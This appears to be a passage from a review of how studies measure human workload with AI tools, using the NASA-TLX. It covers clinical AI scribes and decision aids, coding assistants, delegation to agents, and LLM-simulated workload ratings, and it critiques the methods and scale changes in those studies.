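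### Programs that write a doctor's notes

Rated workload has fallen most consistently with AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. In the largest randomized trial that Gong and colleagues found, Lukac and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 doctors from 14 specialties to one of two scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual method. The doctors completed the Physician Task Load, a four-question scale related to the NASA-TLX. Scores fell by 39.9 points with DAX Copilot and by 31.7 with Nabla. Time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla but did not change significantly with DAX Copilot, although its users reported the larger fall in workload. Perhaps they found correcting a draft easier than writing one.

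Hudson and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load*, had 40 clinicians use the AI scribe Abridge in one clinic session and their usual method in another, in random order. They used only three NASA-TLX subscales: mental demand, temporal demand and effort. The sum of the three fell from 221.2 with the usual method to 118.2 with Abridge, or from about 74 to 39 per subscale on average.

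All three ratings fell by nearly the same proportion, between 44% and 49%. The clinicians could have given such ratings because they liked the scribe in general, as easily as because their work had really changed. They knew when they were using AI, chose the two sessions themselves, and had presumably heard that the scribe would help.

Larger studies without a control group also found lower workload. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) surveyed clinicians before they started using a scribe and again after 30 days. Their note-writing workload fell, and the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. Most such studies recruited volunteers who were keen to try the software, and clinicians who dislike a scribe may be less likely to complete the second survey.

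Gong and colleagues combined these results with those of another before-and-after study. The reductions in effort and temporal demand were statistically significant, but the 95% interval for mental demand ran from a very large reduction to a large increase. With only two studies, their method makes intervals extremely wide by multiplying the standard error by 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96, because two studies provide little information about differences between clinics.

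*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports lower NASA-TLX scores in a network of emergency departments. Objective measures also showed that clinicians typed fewer characters and completed their notes earlier. But they would also type less if they left more of the AI scribe's mistakes uncorrected. The researchers warn that the work may have moved from writing to spotting errors, and recommend measuring writing, editing and vigilance separately.

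### Decision aids that add work or change nothing

Decision aids, which warn clinicians or recommend what to do, have had less consistent effects than scribes. Kandaswamy and colleagues (2025), also in Gong's review, studied an AI model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a children's emergency department. Among 40 doctors and nurses, the average NASA-TLX score rose from 43 to 57. Gong and colleagues suggest that it rose because clinicians have to check each alert against the patient. The extra work may still be worthwhile if it leads to earlier treatment.

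Another study in the review, by Wenderott and colleagues (2024), followed radiologists who began using AI to find possible tumours in prostate scans. Their NASA-TLX scores did not change significantly (p = .51), but the average reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. Radiologists rate how demanding a task was on the questionnaire, so they could give the same rating to a task that takes 47% longer. A hospital that looked only at the ratings could underestimate how many radiologists it needs.

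In *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system*, Bruckelt, Neumann and colleagues (2026) tested TraumaFlow, a tablet-based decision aid, in real emergencies in Leipzig. It prompts for patient information, fills in the medical record and recommends steps from treatment guidelines. Eighteen junior doctors used it in 30 cases and completed the Raw TLX after each one. For comparison, seven doctors rated ten cases they had managed without it.

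| | With TraumaFlow (30 cases) | Without (10 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw TLX | 35.0 | 34.7 |
| Mental demand | 21.4 | 25.5 |
| Physical demand | 4.5 | 14.5 |

The ten comparison cases are too few to rule out a useful reduction or a troublesome increase in workload. If all the cases were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 9 points lower with TraumaFlow to 10 points higher. The cases were not randomly assigned, and the injuries may have differed in severity.

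If the totals are plain averages of all six ratings, the other four subscales must have averaged about 46 with TraumaFlow and 42 without it. Small increases in those subscales cancelled the small, nonsignificant decreases in mental and physical demand. Some doctors did say that the detailed documentation and frequent prompts made the work feel harder. But an average of 46 is surprisingly high next to a mental demand of 21, and some doctors may have read the performance scale backwards, which would raise the total in both groups.

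Bruckelt also observed cases in person and recorded what happened to TraumaFlow's recommendations. The team carried out 37% of the 74 recommendations that differed from what it was doing or prompted it to act, and might otherwise have overlooked those steps. Another 47% led to neither action nor discussion. The remaining 16% were inappropriate, such as immobilising the neck of a patient with no sign of a neck injury. Since these categories add up to 100%, the doctors apparently followed none of the inappropriate recommendations. This is evidence that they were still using their own judgement, and much better evidence than a workload score.

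The workload score did not reflect one benefit. Doctors rated their workload about the same, but they carried out 27 recommendations that they might have overlooked, and their records were more complete (20.5 of 25 items, compared with 18.4 on the paper forms for the same patients).

### Coding assistants

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) compared workload ratings with a continuous measure of spare attention. Twenty computer science students each read six short Java programs, three of them with help from the chatbot Gemini. After each program, they answered four questions about it without AI and then completed the NASA-TLX.

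During the reading and the quiz, a small motor on the student's shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. Researchers often use this method, called a detection-response task, to measure how much an activity distracts drivers, because people respond more slowly when their main task takes up more of their attention.

The students' reactions were 11.2% slower overall with AI, even though White and colleagues had excluded the moments when students were typing. The slowdown was 12.7% during reading and 6.9% during the quiz, when Gemini was no longer available. Students scored almost the same on the questions, 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without. Raw TLX scores did not differ significantly (p = .180).

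White and colleagues conclude that the students did not notice the extra mental work. In their view, students had to manage the chatbot and check its answers as well as understand the code. The slower reactions during the quiz suggest that students had formed a weaker picture of the code and had to work harder to answer.

The evidence that students worked harder is stronger than the evidence that they didn't notice. The reaction-time analysis used 8,048 responses, while the questionnaire produced only 120 ratings and could easily have missed a modest increase in perceived workload. However, the p-value for reaction times is probably too small, because the statistical model accounted for differences in students' overall speed but not for differences in how much AI slowed them.

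The experiment also limited one of AI's main attractions, which is saving time. Students had to spend at least two and a half minutes on even the shortest programs, so those who understood the AI's explanation immediately had to wait before moving on.

*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) compares 62 developers who used AI with 14 who did not. The AI users rated temporal demand, effort and frustration lower, but mental and physical demand slightly higher. They may have been less hurried but had to think about the AI's suggestions, although small differences are weak evidence when one group has only 14 people.

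All ten developers who solved every part of their assignment had used AI. However, the AI group was much larger, so there would be about an 11% chance of this result even if AI made no difference.

### Altered scales

Many of these studies shortened or changed the NASA-TLX, which makes their results hard to compare. Some averaged the ratings and others added them up. The table converts the published results to the usual 0–100 range where possible.

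| Study | Version | Published result | On a 0–100 scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lukac and colleagues | Four questions | Fall of 39.9 | Fall of 40 if averaged, 10 if added up |
| Hudson and colleagues | Three subscales, added up | 221.2 to 118.2 | 74 to 39 |
| Olson and colleagues | Three subscales | Fall of 2.64 | Fall of about 26 |
| Nawaz and colleagues | Six subscales | 461.3 to 25.0 | 77 to 4 if added up |
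| Muzumala and colleagues | Seven-point scale | 1.86 | 14 or 27 |

Gong and colleagues treat Lukac's result as a fall of 39.9 points out of 100. If the trial instead added up four ratings, the effect was a quarter as large. Olson and colleagues found 2.64, but *Large Language Models in Surgery* explains that this figure comes from a ten-point scale, so it could represent a bigger improvement than Lukac's.

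Nawaz and colleagues tested an AI scribe with eight psychiatrists in simulated consultations. If their published score is the sum of six ratings, the psychiatrists rated the work with the scribe at about 4 out of 100. That is well below the scores of 12 and 15 for waiting in Grier's meta-analysis. The psychiatrists were probably rating how much easier the scribe was than typing, rather than how demanding the work was.

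Muzumala and colleagues asked 12 trainee radiologists to rate an AI tool for diagnosing pneumonia on a seven-point scale. Their average rating becomes 14 or 27 on a 0–100 scale, depending on which of the usual conversions the analyst uses.

Leaving out subscales can favour the AI. Hudson and colleagues chose mental demand, temporal demand and effort because they were relevant to writing notes. But a clinician who has to correct a poor draft may feel frustrated or doubt the quality of the result, and the shortened questionnaire doesn't measure either. In the TraumaFlow study, a questionnaire with only mental and physical demand would have suggested that the aid reduced workload, although the total for the full questionnaire did not change.

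The reversed performance scale can confuse participants, which is a good reason to want to change it. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), a study of professional programmers, the researchers kept the standard format for consistency, and some participants noticed the reversal only after several tasks.

Pascoal, Naranjo Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE-AR*, dropped the NASA-TLX's performance scale and used five-point ratings for the rest. They studied a design for an augmented-reality aid for rescue workers, not an AI assistant, but their study shows how much researchers can change the questionnaire while keeping its name. The 19 participants, mostly students and researchers, had no working system to try, so they rated the workload they imagined it would cause. The averages were all between 2.5 and 3.0. Pascoal and colleagues report reduced cognitive load, but they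 didn't ask for ratings of any other way of working, so they had no comparison to support that claim.

Even the standard subscales can't show that a tool is easy to use if the study has no comparison condition. *Prompt-with-Me* (2025), which tested a tool for organising the instructions that programmers give to AI, reports an average Raw TLX score of 21.1. The researchers compared this with fixed bands, which class 10 to 29 as medium and would class waiting as medium too, and concluded that the tool imposed only a light load.

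Researchers who need to know where mental effort comes from can use a questionnaire other than the NASA-TLX. *Toward Inclusive AI-Driven Development* (2025) used one that separately measures the difficulty of the task, the burden of how it is presented, and the effort that goes into learning. The researchers chose it partly because a modified NASA-TLX would have needed its own validation.

### Rating work that an agent does

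When a person delegates hours of work to an AI agent, a single workload rating at the end might reflect giving the instructions, waiting, reviewing the work, or a mix of these.

Suppose an analyst takes four hours to write a report by hand and rates the workload at 55. With an agent, she spends 20 minutes giving instructions, three hours waiting and 40 minutes reviewing the result:

| Stage | Minutes | Raw TLX |
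| --- | --- | --- |
| Giving instructions | 20 | 60 |
| Waiting | 180 | 10 |
| Reviewing | 40 | 75 |

The time-weighted average over the four hours is 25. If the analyst rates the whole period that way, the agent seems to have cut her workload by 30 points. But she could just as honestly answer 75 if she mostly remembers the review, and then the agent seems to have raised her workload by 20 points.

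Rating each stage separately and recording how long it took would show that she worked for one hour instead of four, but that most of that hour was harder than writing the report herself. Her employer might then give her time to recover between reviews, or have the agent submit its work in smaller pieces.

The experiment by White and colleagues has a simpler version of this problem, because each rating covered both the reading with AI and the quiz without it. Students who found the reading easier but the quiz harder might have given the same overall rating as before. Reaction times were measured throughout, so they could be compared between the two stages.

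Researchers need to take particular care with the waiting stage, because few people would watch an agent for three hours. If the analyst answers emails while she waits, her rating of that period measures the workload of answering emails. If she supervises five agents, one may interrupt her with a question while she is reviewing another's work. Separate ratings for each agent's task could then miss the strain of switching between them, so researchers should also ask her to rate the workload of the past hour as a whole.

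Studies should also collect ratings after failed attempts, because ratings from successful runs alone will make delegation look easier than it is. If the agent's report is unusable and the analyst has to spend four hours writing it herself, the study should count that time as part of the workload of using the agent.

A low workload rating for the review is ambiguous, as it is for checking a doctor's notes. The agent's work may be clear and well organised, or the analyst may have approved it without reading it. Planting a few errors in the report would help distinguish between the two.

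### Forecasting workload with simulated users

Kuo and colleagues asked whether an AI model could predict workload ratings before anyone had tried a task. They recruited 162 people online and assigned each person one of three kinds of task: drafting an email, shopping on a website, or solving a mystery by asking a chatbot for clues. Each person completed ordinary, more complex and badly presented versions of the task, in varying order, and filled in the Raw TLX after each. The badly presented shop, for example, hid product names until the user moved the pointer over a picture.

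The researchers then had Gemini 3.1 Pro produce the same number of ratings. They tried four sets of instructions. In two, the model answered as an AI estimating a human's workload, and in the other two it answered as if it were a person. In one of each pair, it only read the materials. In the other, it first carried out the task by writing the email, using the website through a browser or talking to the chatbot.

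Imagining being a person and carrying out the task gave the best match with human ratings. The correlation was highest for the chatbot task, at 0.83. These are the average scores for that method, converted to a 0–100 scale:

| Task | Rated by | Ordinary | More complex | Badly presented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email | People | 48 | 53 | 51 |
| Email | Simulated users | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| Website | People | 20 | 26 | 33 |
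| Website | Simulated users | 20 | 31 | 25 |
| Chatbot | People | 46 | 57 | 52 |
| Chatbot | Simulated users | 17 | 23 | 22 |

The simulated users correctly rated both altered versions as harder than the ordinary one. But they rated the complex website as harder than the badly presented one, while people did the reverse. A designer who relied on the simulation to choose between those two websites would have picked the wrong one. The order was also reversed for the email task, although the difference in the human ratings was too small to be significant.

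The correlation of 0.83 makes the forecasts look better than this because it combines differences between versions of the task with differences between subscales. Kuo and colleagues calculated it from 54 pairs of averages, one for each combination of three sets of scenarios, three versions and six subscales. A model that simply rated computer work as more mentally than physically demanding would get part of that correlation, even if it couldn't predict which version was harder.

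The simulated ratings were also far too low for the email and chatbot tasks. Kuo and colleagues reduced the errors with a correction based on the human ratings, but they tested it on the same ratings, separately for each task. The correction for one task may not work for another, because simulated users underestimated the workload of the ordinary email task by 38 points but were almost exactly right about the ordinary website.

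Kuo and colleagues propose the method for improving designs before testing them on people, not as a replacement for those tests. They consider it more suitable for comparing a design with its earlier version than for comparing two redesigns. They also warn that the model misses some sources of workload. For instance, its explanations for the website didn't mention the hidden product names, which may be why it underestimated that version's workload. Their main experiments used only one model, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 also reversed the order of the two altered email tasks.

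The human ratings also show how an assistant's behaviour affects workload. Workload rose by 6 points when the chatbot repeated each request, summarised what it had just shown and kept inviting the user to continue. It rose by 11 points when the chatbot changed its style, inserted advertisements and kept renumbering the files.

Simulated users' ratings also vary much less than people's. For the ordinary email task, the standard deviation was about 23 points among people and less than 2 among simulated users. A researcher who treated the simulated ratings as if they came from real people could therefore find a statistically significant difference between two designs that real users would hardly notice.
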